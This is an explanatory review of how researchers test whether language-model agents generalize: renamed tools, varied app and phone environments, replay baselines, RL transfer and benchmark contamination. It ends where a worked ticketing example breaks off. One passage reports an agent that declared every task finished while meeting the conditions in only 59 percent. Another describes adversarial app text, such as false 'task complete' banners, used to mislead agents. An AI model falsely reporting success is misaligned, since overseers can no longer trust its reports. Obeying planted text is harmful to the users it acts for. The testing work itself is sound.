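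The researchers then gave all the tools new names at test time. The success rate was 66 percent, and the model made about as many calls as before, with equally few errors. The 1,436 test questions were enough to reveal a large effect, so the model's improvement didn't depend on memorizing the exact names. The main test setting also made choosing a tool easier by listing only those relevant to the type of question.

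A model could still have memorized a procedure, such as "find the earlier image, then compare", and carried it out under the new names as long as it could tell which tool was which. To detect that, a tester has to change the tools or the questions. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues left one group of tools, used to retrieve earlier images, out of the training data. On questions that needed those tools, fine-tuning raised the success rate only from 5.7 to 10.9 percent.

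Other fine-tuned agents fail when the wording changes only slightly. In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) studied ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household chores by typing commands such as "go to drawer 1". Agent-FLAN, a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned partly on recordings of this game, completed 67.2 percent of the tasks, while the standard chat version completed 22.4 percent. But in their example, reordering the descriptions of the available actions made Agent-FLAN fail. They conclude that it had memorized which action follows which observation, probably because it had trained in only a few hand-built environments.

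*AgentRM* (2025) rewords several ALFWorld commands. "Go to" becomes "move to", "clean the plate with the sink" becomes "clean the plate using the sink", and "take the apple from the table" becomes "from the table take the apple". The researchers changed the game and the prompt's examples to match, so the agent can see how to use the new commands, which are as easy to understand as the old ones. Lost information or extra effort would be unlikely to explain a large drop in performance after such a change, so memorized wording would be the most likely cause. Although these changes look much milder than renaming a command `func_7`, they test memorization more specifically.

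### Learning undocumented tools by trying them

When neither the name nor the description reveals what a tool does, an agent can still try the tool and look at the result. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works. In one of its tests, each task comes with two to four simple functions, such as one that computes the area of a polygon. The researchers made the function names anonymous and removed some or all of the documentation.

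ToolObserver records an agent's tool calls, along with the results or error messages, as the agent attempts a task. A second language model uses this record to rewrite the tool descriptions, and the agent tries again with them. Neither model is given the correct answer. The cycle repeats until the descriptions stop changing or it reaches a fixed limit.

With anonymous names and no other documentation, GPT-5 reached 80 percent accuracy after this process, while an earlier method that tests each tool separately reached 44 percent. In another condition, the agent received the real descriptions but nothing about the parameters. At first, GPT-5 solved no tasks because it kept calling the tools without arguments. After ToolObserver rewrote the descriptions, GPT-5 solved 86 percent, compared with 95 percent with complete documentation. It had failed at first because it lacked information that it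 could recover with a few rounds of trial and error, not because it relied on memorized names or couldn't do the tasks.

Much less could be learned about a tool when its effect was harder to see. Unlike a polygon calculation, which shows what a function does, a single chess move reveals very little about the program that suggested it. In a chess test, GPT-5 chose among four tools that suggest moves, each designed for a different phase of the game. Without documentation, it picked the best tool 23.5 percent of the time, about chance level. After learning from 200 training examples, it picked the best one 40.1 percent of the time, compared with 64.4 percent with full documentation.

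A renaming test without descriptions therefore tests exploration, and its results depend on how much the agent can learn from trial calls and how safe those calls are. An agent can safely try an unknown polygon function, but not a `func_3` that might delete a customer's account.

### Which comparisons separate the explanations

The simplest renaming test is to replace every name with a random string and measure the drop in performance, but this doesn't separate the three explanations. A tester can separate them by running the same tasks under conditions that differ in one respect at a time. The table shows what each explanation alone predicts, compared with results under the original names and full descriptions.

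| Condition | Memorized names | Lost information | Extra effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names that are equally clear, full descriptions | Score falls | No change | Little or no change |
| Meaningless names, full descriptions | Score falls | No change | Score falls and reasoning gets longer |
| Meaningless names, no descriptions | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls |
| Meaningless names, full descriptions, more reasoning allowed | Score stays low | No change | Score recovers |

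The most useful condition for detecting memorized names replaces them with equally clear new ones and leaves the descriptions unchanged. For example, `cancel_meeting` could become `call_off_appointment`. If the new name fits the tool less well than the old one did, the test also measures the effect of losing information. Qi and colleagues replaced `book_flight` with `trip_reservation`, which is less specific because it could also refer to a hotel.

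When tools have meaningless names, a tester can check whether lost information is hurting the agent by comparing its scores with and without tool descriptions. If the score recovers when the agent gets a full description of each tool, the original names contained information that the agent needed. A description that seems complete to its author may still leave something out, so the tester can also provide a glossary, which tells the agent that `func_7` is the tool formerly called `cancel_meeting`. If the agent succeeds with the glossary but not with the description, the description was probably inadequate.

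Raising the reasoning limit tests whether a model's score fell because renamed tools take more reasoning to use. If the score recovers, that doesn't rule out memorization, because the model may have used the extra reasoning to notice and correct a memorized name. Calls to names no longer in the list are better evidence of memorization, and a tester can count them in any condition. The number of reasoning tokens is also worth recording, because a model that keeps its score by reasoning four times as long costs more to run and may fail under a lower limit.

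## Software environments generated in many versions

Renaming a tool changes what an agent reads about one action. A tester can also vary a whole app, including its colors, wording and stored data, and give the agent the same job in every version. This resembles generating new levels of a game, except that the app has to keep working after each change and the success check has to suit every version.

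### A calendar defined by a text file

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides six small apps for such tests: a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list, maps, a shop and a code editor. A text file describes each app's complete starting state, which consists of style settings (colors, fonts and button shapes) and content. The calendar's content is a list of events with titles, dates and descriptions. A tester can change style and content separately, for example by switching the background from white to black or by adding fifty events. On the five-by-five board, the color of the floor and the position of the coin would be separate settings.

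The agent clicks, types and scrolls as a person would, and each action updates the state. A run succeeds only if the state matches a target exactly. For "add buy milk to my todo list", the list must contain the new item and everything else must be unchanged. The agent can use any sequence of actions, but it fails if it also deletes an appointment.

### Eight versions of six apps

The experiment used fifteen simple tasks and eight versions of the apps. Besides the default, three versions changed the appearance (a dark theme, black and white, and a hard-to-read script font) and four changed the content (German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions and adversarial text). Each change applied to all six apps at once. The researchers report more than 10,000 runs with seven agents, using three random seeds per task, though their detailed tables cover six models. The table gives average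 success rates in percent over all fifteen tasks.

| Model | Default | Dark theme | Black and white | Script font | German | Long text | Misleading text | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 81 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 82 | 79 | 81 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75 | 69 | 77 | 76 | 82 | 78 | 75 | 75 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41 | 5 | 42 | 43 | 42 | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| Kimi-VL-3B | 21 | 12 | 29 | 23 | 2 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
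| Qwen2.5-VL | 8 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 23 | 10 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The paper's best-known result is that Kimi-VL's success rate ranged from 4 to 63 percent across versions, but in the table it ranges from 2 to 29 percent. The higher figures come from a chart that leaves out, for each agent, the tasks it never solved in any version. The ratio between the two sets of figures suggests that about seven of the fifteen tasks remained for Kimi-VL. This filter has some justification, because a task that an agent always fails can't be used to measure the effect of the version. But it widens the gap from 27 to 59 percentage points. It also leaves each agent with a different set of tasks, so the filtered averages shouldn't be used to compare agents.

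The strongest models varied much less. GPT-4o scored between 78 and 84 percent and Claude 4 Sonnet between 69 and 82. GPT-4o scored lowest in the default version and highest with the hard-to-read font. It would be strange if that font helped, especially since GPT-4o also received the page as text. With three runs per task, a six-point range over eight versions could easily be chance. Both models have since been superseded.

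UI-TARS, which works from screenshots alone, fell from 41 to 5 percent in the dark theme, a drop too large to be chance. It opened an irrelevant app in half of the dark-theme runs, compared with 5 percent in the default version. Ullrich and colleagues also tested different screen sizes. At 1920 by 1080 pixels, UI-TARS solved 6 percent of tasks in the dark theme and 69 percent in the default (apparently after filtering). At 1280 by 720 pixels, it solved 61 and 63 percent. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that lower contrast may be the cause, but the colors are the same at both sizes, so contrast alone can't explain the failure. A tester who used only the larger screen would have blamed dark themes in general.

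### Spread within one version and across versions

The researchers measure reliability by comparing the standard deviation of a task's result over repeated runs in a single version with the standard deviation over the runs in all versions together. If an agent succeeds in 90 percent of runs in one version and 10 percent in another, the standard deviation is 0.3 within each version but 0.5 overall, so testing only one version makes the agent look steadier than it is. For Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, the overall standard deviation was often more than twice that for a single version.

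The number of runs may explain a small part of that difference. For an agent that succeeds half the time in every version, the standard deviation of three runs averages about 0.43 and that of 24 runs about 0.50, a gap far too small to explain a factor of two.

An agent can have a low spread because it fails consistently. In a side experiment, GPT-4o had to add items to the to-do list using screenshots alone. It failed in all ten designs, so its spread was zero.

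### When the app's text misleads

The three appearance changes preserve the task as long as the agent can still read the screen. Kimi-VL scored between 12 and 29 percent on the default and these three versions, and its lowest scores came from changes to the content. German text and long descriptions preserve the task for an agent that reads German and can process a long page. An agent that fails on those versions lacks a skill, which matters if its users have German apps.

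Misleading or adversarial text, such as a banner falsely stating that the task is complete, leaves the correct final state unchanged and reachable, so an agent can safely ignore it. But the text is false evidence, like a "left" button that moves the robot right, and an agent can't always tell whether a message comes from the app or from someone trying to deceive it. Failures here are evidence of gullibility, which is worth testing, but they shouldn't be averaged with failures caused by a new font.

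The labels also don't predict the effect. Qwen2.5-VL's success rate rose from 8 to 23 percent with misleading descriptions, partly because it rose from 6 to 100 percent on the task of opening a requested page.

### Random details and moved icons

Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024), in *AndroidWorld*, wrote 116 task templates for 20 real Android apps, such as "Send a text message to {phone_number} with message: {message}". A random seed fills in the details, prepares the phone's data and determines what the checking program will look for, here a row in the phone's message database. According to *MAPLE* (2026), such checks occasionally reject a valid alternative way of doing a task.

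An agent based on GPT-4 Turbo completed 27.6, 26.3 and 33.2 percent of the tasks with three different seeds. The best and worst results differ by 6.9 percentage points, or eight tasks. Much of that gap could come from variation between repeated runs, since *AndroidFlux* (2026) found differences of up to 5.2 percentage points even when seeds were fixed.

A closer look at five tasks gave clearer evidence. The agent never managed to add an expense or edit a note in 20 attempts with one fixed seed, but it managed both fairly often when the seed varied. The expense app shows its categories in a row that scrolls sideways. "Housing" is visible at once, but "Food" is hidden, and the agent never discovered that it could scroll. The same template can therefore produce easier or harder tasks depending on the seed, as happens with levels in a game.

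In 2024, the best agent completed 30.6 percent of AndroidWorld tasks. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a system that reached 100 percent on tasks generated from seeds 30 and 31. Rawles and colleagues used seed 30 for their main results, so it has been public for two years. A developer who improves an agent on seed 30 and then reports its score on that seed is testing on training levels, even though the generator could supply millions of other levels.

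*B-MoCA* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2024) runs the same 131 phone tasks on 45 device setups, with randomized icon positions, icon sizes, wallpaper, language and device type. GPT-4o's success rate was 55.7 percent on a plain setup, 48.9 percent when icons had different positions and sizes, and 42.8 percent when the wallpaper and language changed too. When the researchers changed one factor at a time, moving the icons lowered the success rate most. Once, the agent couldn't find Wikipedia on the home screen and tapped the Walmart icon instead.

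Some of that loss may come from harder tasks. If an icon is missing from the home screen, the agent has to open the full list of apps first. That takes an extra step, and "open Calculator" allows only four. This is like adding a cell to the corridor. A perfect agent would still succeed, but an agent that wastes a step or two may now run out of steps.

### Replaying a recording

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built a counterpart for apps to Brute, the program that replayed button presses on Atari. Their script repeats the taps and keystrokes from recorded successful runs by leading models, without using any information from the screen. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks in which each task always starts in the same state, the script succeeded in 71.1 percent of tasks, compared with 70.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose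 runs it replayed. On 96 tasks from MobileWorld, the script scored 41.5 percent and its source, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 32.7 percent.

The script can outscore the model it copies because it needs only one successful recording of a task, which will work every time in a deterministic environment. If the model solves a task with probability p and the researchers record k attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and five attempts, that is 83 percent.

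The experiment shows that one can't tell from a score on these fixed benchmarks whether an agent reads the screen or repeats a recording. The researchers go further and conclude that the benchmarks largely measure whether the correct sequence of actions is known. That goes too far, for the same reason that Brute's scores didn't prove DQN had memorized its games. The models had to find the sequence before the script could copy it.

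Their own environment, DigiWorld, makes the distinction possible. It has 15 Android apps, including a bank, an email program and a music player, with 387 task templates and over 4,300 specific tasks. Each app has about ten sets of stored data, ten visual themes and ten starting screens, giving more than 3.2 million usable combinations. The replay script succeeded in 6.9 percent of cases, mostly on tasks such as logging out, where the button never moves. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 45.7 percent. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as Claude, and GPT-5.4 did clearly worse.

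With so many combinations, nobody can inspect each one, so three automatic checks look for broken tasks before any agent runs:

- *Coherence*: a task may refer only to people, rooms or accounts that exist in the stored data.
- *Feasibility*: the data must allow the task. Sending $200 requires a balance of at least $200.
- *Triviality*: the program runs the success check on the starting state and discards the combination if it already passes.

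These checks are weaker than a search for a path through a maze, because they confirm only that the stated conditions hold. A button hidden by a particular theme could still make a task impossible.

To see which factors matter, D'Oro and colleagues compared pairs of configurations that differ in only one factor and averaged the size of the difference in success rate. For Claude, the average was 0.19 for the details of the task, 0.17 for the stored data, 0.16 for the theme and 0.14 for the starting screen. These averages don't measure how much each change lowers the success rate, because they count gains and losses alike. Chance differences therefore add up instead of canceling, and pairs with identical settings would provide a baseline for how large those differences are.

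### One control at a time

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) makes the most tightly controlled changes. It has 65 tasks on six imitation Russian websites, including a bookstore, a hotel search and a rail ticket office. A setting replaces a single control on a site while the request and the conditions for success stay the same. For example, the agent clicks a day in a pop-up calendar in one version and types the date into a field in another. The 33 such alternatives produce 87 variants of the original tasks.

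Every version of a control sends the same message to a log when the user chooses a date, and the checking program reads only the log, so it doesn't need to be adjusted for each version. This check also catches agents that declare success too early. One combination of model and software declared every task finished but had met the conditions in only 59 percent of them.

If an agent succeeds with the calendar and repeatedly fails with the typed field, the date control is responsible. The typed field may still just be harder, since the agent must also type "4 October 2026" in the format the field expects. The published results don't yet separate the original tasks from the variants, so they don't show how sensitive current agents are to such changes.

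Other projects generate whole websites. *StressWeb* (2026) turns written specifications into ten working sites, and *WebForge* (2026) uses AI agents to produce a site together with a task and its answer. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs 244 sites from real web addresses and includes 12,984 tasks. These collections offer much more variety than a single bookstore site with different date fields. But two generated sites differ in many ways at once, so a failure on one is as hard to explain as a failure on a randomly seeded game level.

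### Cost, numbers and what users meet

Procgen's billions of seeds were useful mainly because agents needed thousands of levels for training. A test needs fewer versions. D'Oro and colleagues ran each model 7,740 times, which covers at most 0.25% of DigiWorld's combinations. A random sample of that size is enough to estimate an average, though it will miss a failure that occurs only with one combination of theme and starting screen. Large totals also exaggerate variety, because "Send $50" and "Send $200" count as two tasks even though an agent that can do one can nearly always do the other.

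Each run costs more than an episode of a game because the language model has to process every screen. The environment itself is cheap to run, since OpenApps needs only one ordinary processor. In one WebPageBench run with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 152 tasks cost $17.88 and took an average of 221 seconds each. At that rate, 10,000 runs, the number of episodes behind each CoinRun score, would cost about $1,180 and take 26 days if done one at a time. Doing them in parallel would take less time but cost the same.

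A game's generator defines the game, so its held-out levels are the kind that matter, but an app's generator reflects somebody's guess about what users have on their screens. Ullrich and colleagues checked theirs with a small test on the to-do app, using popular fonts and color schemes and widely used languages. GPT-4o, with the page supplied as text, succeeded every time. UI-TARS succeeded every time in nine of the ten designs but in only a third of runs with Roboto, a very common font. The test had only three tasks, so the Roboto result needs repeating. The other ordinary designs caused far less trouble than the deliberately difficult ones.

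An average over versions also reflects the success rate users would see only if each version is weighted by the share of users who have it. UI-TARS scored 41 percent in the default version and 5 percent in the dark theme. If 30 percent of users had the dark theme and the rest had the default, its expected success rate would be 30 percent, but weighting the two versions equally gives 23 percent.

### A phone on which it is always Sunday

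Testing agents on CoinRun's held-out levels couldn't show that they ignored the coin, because the generator never moved it. AndroidWorld also keeps some things constant to make runs repeatable. It installs fixed versions of the apps and resets the phone's clock to 15:34 on Sunday, October 15, 2023, before every task.

One AndroidWorld template asks the agent to delete all calendar events "scheduled for this {day_of_week}". The seed picks the day and fills the calendar, but "this Tuesday" is October 17 under every seed. An agent that had learned "Tuesday means the 17th" would pass on all of AndroidWorld's millions of task variations and then delete the wrong appointments on a real phone. A perfect score on new seeds would not show whether an agent had learned this rule or was reading the date from the screen. A capable model probably reads the date, and no published result suggests that any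 agent uses the rule.

To find out whether an agent reads the date or has memorized the calendar, a tester can set the clock forward 30 days, to a Tuesday, move every event by the same number of days and give the agent the same kind of request. The task stays the same as long as the request names a day later in the week, so that the date of "this Friday" is clear. An agent that reads the date will delete the events on November 17, while one that memorized the old calendar will look for Friday on the 20th.

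## Language-model agents trained in a few environments

An agent can learn that "this Tuesday" means October 17 only by training on that particular phone. Until recently this was a minor worry, because developers mostly trained language models on text and used environments such as AndroidWorld for testing. Now they also train models by reinforcement learning in simulated shops, apps and code repositories. Like DQN, these agents therefore have specific training environments, and researchers can test them in others.

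### Eight attempts at the same task

Most of the studies below train with GRPO, a method in which the model attempts the same task several times and learns from the differences. Each attempt gets a score, and the program computes

(score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training scores each attempt at a task by subtracting the average reward across attempts from that attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. It makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative. If success earns 1, failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

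The method needs an environment that a program can reset and score thousands of times. A real airline won't let an agent book the same seat eight times for practice, so developers build imitations. *Agent-World* (2026), which presents a large collection of them, adds that real services often restrict access and that imitations are expensive to build by hand. Developers can therefore train an agent on only a few kinds of software, while users use it with many more.

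### One training environment, four others

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in one environment at a time and tested them in five. In WebShop the agent buys a product that fits a description, in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine, and in TextCraft it crafts items from *Minecraft*. ALFWorld is the text game of household chores, and BabyAI is a grid world. The table gives the 7B model's scores out of 100, averaged over eight attempts per task.

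| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 | |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 | +4.75 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 | +5.91 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 | +6.65 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 | +3.13 |
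| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 | −3.23 |

Training raised scores by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.44 points in the other environments. Across both models, 28 of the 40 scores in other environments went up. Training transferred much better to new tasks in the same environment. After training only on WebShop's easier tasks, the 7B model's score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

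Some of the transfer plausibly comes from better search queries. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into WebShop's search bar, while the model trained on SearchQA had learned to search for the key details.

The worst result is the 7B model's fall from 28.59 to 10.25 on WebShop after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop doesn't. Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to depend on the list. That would be a shortcut like "go right" in CoinRun, but the smaller model's results don't fully fit this explanation. The same training raised its WebShop score from 15.30 to 28.36 and lowered its ALFWorld score from 13.19 to 4.50, although neither environment provides a list. Adding the list to WebShop, or removing it from BabyAI during training, would test the explanation directly.

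Training in a second environment had little effect on performance in the first. After the WebShop agent trained in TextCraft, it scored 82.50 in TextCraft, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them. But training in a second environment could harm performance in a third. The TextCraft agent's WebShop score dropped from 38.30 to 23.0 after it trained in BabyAI.

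### Longer observations and longer plans

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with Llama-3.1-8B in WebShop, ALFWorld, the puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld. Sixteen of the 18 scores outside the training environment fell.

The models' different starting points may explain much of the disagreement. The base model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues prepared two versions of it. One trained briefly with reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the other learned from recorded runs in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Many of the losses therefore come partly from forgetting what this preparation taught. The Qwen models had no such preparation, so they had less to forget and could still pick up general habits of acting in steps.

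Liu and colleagues then asked which environments did the least harm. They measured *state information richness* by the average number of characters in an observation, and *planning complexity* by the average length of an episode, counting every failure as 50 steps. The last column of the table is calculated from their success rates for the second version of the model.

| Trained in | Characters per observation | Average steps | Average change in the other three (points) |
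|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

The two environments that are high on both measures rank highest. Realism doesn't seem to matter much, since an abstract puzzle did better than a simulated household. The Sokoban agent kept its lead after training for twice as long, so its lead wasn't just a result of learning less. But many other properties could explain the order of just four environments, and Liu and colleagues call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". The step count also partly reflects how often the model fails, so an environment can look complex just because this model is bad at it.

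They could test one of the two properties by changing it. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant text to the observations, such as a remark that the wall is blue, without changing the task. Like the altered pictures in game training, this teaches the agent to ignore what doesn't matter. In all six comparisons, the combined success rate in the other environments was higher than without the added text, by between 6 and 33 percent. But 14 of the 15 individual scores were still below the model's scores before training, so the method mostly just reduced the loss. They also suggest describing a monitor that shows a random WebShop page, but the remark about the wall makes a cleaner experiment because it doesn't expose the agent to text from a test environment.

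### From ten environments to two thousand

A developer who can't predict where an agent will be used can also train it in more environments. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 generators of reasoning problems, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 generators and tested them on 50 others. Performance consistently improved with the number of generators. Even one generator can produce unlimited problems, so the improvement came from the greater variety of problems rather than a larger supply.

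*Agent-World* measured how tool-using agents improve as the number of training environments grows. Its developers had AI agents collect data from the web and write tools for it, which produced 1,978 environments. As the number used for training grew from zero to all 1,978, the average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4 to 38.5 percent, with the largest gains between 10 and 500 environments and smaller ones after that. Half of the rise came from a single web-search test, where the score went from 7 to 47 percent. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns much earlier, between 50 and 85 environments, on a different test.

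These counts depend on what qualifies as a new environment. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, separated several kinds of variety. They defined the loss as L = −log p, where p is the success rate on held-out tests, and fitted

L = L∞ + K · D^(−α),

where D is the amount of variety, K is a constant and L∞ is the loss that no amount of variety removes. Doubling D multiplies the removable part of the loss by 2^(−α).

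| What increases | Example | α | Removable loss eliminated by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds | Another code repository or app | 0.44 | 26% |
| Structures | Different tools or rules in the same world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Attempts | More tries at the same task | 0.11 | 7% |
| Content | Another seed or bug report in the same repository | 0.07 | 5% |

In one comparison, He and colleagues kept the number of environments and the amount of compute fixed. Replacing 64 variants of one repository with 8 variants each of eight repositories raised the success rate in unseen repositories from 18.0 to 26.1 percent. The experiments used few worlds (the main coding set had 11 repositories), so the curve can't reliably predict the effect of training on a thousand. He and colleagues are confident in the order of the exponents but not in their exact values.

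Training on more environments doesn't always help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on up to 200 environments with pictures, keeping total computation fixed, and performance did not rise steadily with the number of environments. A 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on single-step tasks in unseen environments was 13.8 percent before training, 17.6 percent after training on all 200 environments, and 21.0 percent after training on 30 chosen to cover different skills without conflicting. This may be partly because, with total computation fixed, each environment gets less training when there are 200 of them.

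A software environment, with its own tools and data, is more like a whole game than a level, so comparing Agent-World's 500 environments with the 10,000 levels that some Procgen games needed doesn't show that language models need less variety. The nearest thing to a level is a new seed in the same environment. New seeds hardly helped in He and colleagues' experiments, but they closed the gap in Procgen because the test used new levels of the same game. The curves also flatten for different reasons. CoinRun's flattened when the test score had caught up with the training score, at almost 100 percent. Agent-World's flattened at under 40 percent, which may reflect the limits of a small model as much as how much variety is enough.

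### Held out from what?

All of these studies count an environment as unseen, or "held-out", if the agent did no reinforcement learning there, which rules out exposure only in the last stage of training. BabyAI has been public since 2018, ALFWorld since 2020 and WebShop since 2022. Qwen2.5's developers have not published its training corpus, which could well contain the environments' code, papers about them and recordings of successful runs.

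A model's earlier training matters a good deal. After the Llama model was trained in Sokoban, its WebShop score fell by 56 percent if its earlier training had used only reinforcement learning, and by 11 percent if that training had included recorded runs, some of them from WebShop. Liu and colleagues could make this comparison because they ran the earlier training themselves. People outside the company that trained a model can't make the same comparison for its pretraining.

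Researchers call it *contamination* when test items or their answers end up in the training data. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects. The agent has to change the code so that hidden tests pass, but the developers' fixes have been on the web for years. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning the benchmark. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. The Decoder reports that these models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

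The recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, also had a public part. OpenAI later reported that the best pass rate on that part rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and stops agents from looking up the published fix during a test. Leading systems now solve almost all the tasks. The fixes are still older than the models, so the new rules can't rule out that the models memorized them during training.

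A model that can recite a fix must have seen it, but it might have solved the task without having seen the fix. To measure how much the memory helps, a tester has to remove the memory and leave the task unchanged.

### The same repository under other names

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did this with transformations that preserve the task. Their program rewords the bug report, renames the project's files and functions, reorders the definitions within each file, and rewrites the code around the bug in a different style. For example, `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere. The renaming is reversible, so the program can translate the agent's commands back and run the original tests on its solution. Reordered or rewritten code must pass every test that passed before and still fail the ones that expose the bug.

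They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. All four changes together lowered success on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming lowered it more than any other single change. The agents also took more steps. More than 80 percent of the extra steps went into exploring the repository, which suggests that the agents had partly known where to look in the original version.

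Renaming can make a task harder for reasons other than memory, as the planning and tool experiments showed, and "ledger" is a poor name for a database query. Chen and colleagues therefore applied the same changes to bug reports written after the models' release. The agents again needed more steps, but their success rate stayed about the same. If bad names were the whole explanation, it should have fallen there too. This control makes the result much more convincing than a drop on the old benchmark alone. However, if the newer tasks were easier, the agents might have been able to take the extra steps and still succeed.

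The researchers also tested the models' memory directly by showing them bug reports piece by piece, without the code. Human judges found signs of recall for more than 65 percent of the tasks. Some of these signs are weak evidence of contamination, such as naming the right file, which anyone who knows a library well can often guess from a description of the bug. For more than 18 percent of the tasks, the models recalled parts of the fix or its tests, which is stronger evidence.

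*SWE Atlas* (2026), by contrast, provides good evidence against recitation. It compared agents' successful solutions with the original ones on tasks such as reorganizing code, and found far too little overlap for the agents to have copied. But an agent that remembers which file to open and then writes its own fix would pass the same check, and the disguised repositories added the most work when agents had to find the right place in the code.

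### New tasks of a familiar kind

The obvious remedy is to test on tasks that didn't exist when training ended. A model can't have memorized the fix for a bug that nobody had reported yet, and it is unlikely to have been trained on one particular combination of names, dates and balances out of millions. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* instead uses 100 new tasks written by experts, 76 of which remain private. Its developers checked the tasks for similarity to 93 public benchmarks.

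Testing on new bugs removes memorized answers but leaves nearly everything else the model may have learned. If the bug is in a popular web framework, the model may have read the framework's manual, its source code and a decade of discussion about its design. In He and colleagues' terms, a new bug report changes only the content, not the world. An invented world may also be familiar, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized Sokoban even with every name replaced by a random string.

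If a test generator is public, a developer may have trained an agent on it, deliberately or not. In that case, each new seed only produces a held-out level from the training generator.

No outsider can currently certify that a model has never seen anything like a given task, so testers can make only limited claims. The developer can verify that the agent did no reinforcement learning in the test environment, and anyone can verify that the task was written after the model's release.

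### When familiarity is useful

One can reasonably object that this old problem matters less for language models. Unlike DQN, they start with some knowledge of shops, kitchens and file systems, and a few weeks of practice in one environment may not displace it. In support of this, most of the transfers that Xi and colleagues measured were positive, and the models that lost points on disguised versions of old tasks handled equally disguised new ones.

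The protection is incomplete, though. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed the requests, tools, observations and subject areas that tool-using agents faced. Performance fell to varying degrees, both for agents trained on examples and for those trained by reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that letting the model reason in writing before each action during training didn't always improve results in the training environment, but it preserved more of the model's ability elsewhere.

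Users also often want an agent to have prior knowledge. Someone who maintains a well-known open-source library is better off with an agent that can already locate everything in it, so the score on the original repositories is the relevant one. A company whose code has never been public should give more weight to the score on the disguised version and expect longer runs.

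## A worked test of an agent in a ticketing system

Before a company lets an agent handle its customer-support tickets, it can test whether the agent copes with different tickets, a different color scheme or different tool names. The company, agent and scores in the example below are invented. The test design combines methods researchers have used on games and on language-model agents.

### One request and five tools

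A generator fills a database with customers, staff and 200 tickets, then writes a request such as "Set Lena Fischer's open ticket to high priority and assign it to Omar Haddad." Lena Fischer has one open ticket and two closed ones, and the database also contains a Lena Fisher. The agent has five tools: `search_tickets`, `open_ticket`, `set_priority`, `assign_ticket` and `close_ticket`. After each call, the agent receives a screenshot of the current page, so the tester can change the look of the pages and the names of the tools separately.

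A checking program compares the final database with a target. The right ticket must have the new priority and the new owner, and everything else must be unchanged, so an agent that also closes the ticket fails. The agent may make its calls in any order. Seeds 1 to 100 produce the 100 original tasks.

Some of these tasks may be faulty before the tester changes anything. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that also compares final databases. They left out 24 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong expected answers and ambiguous requests.

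A scripted solution can catch many such errors. It is a short program that looks up the right ticket in the generator's records and makes the four necessary calls. If the check rejects the result, either the task or the check is broken. The check is too lenient if it accepts the untouched database or the result of a second script that changes one of the closed tickets.

### Three changes

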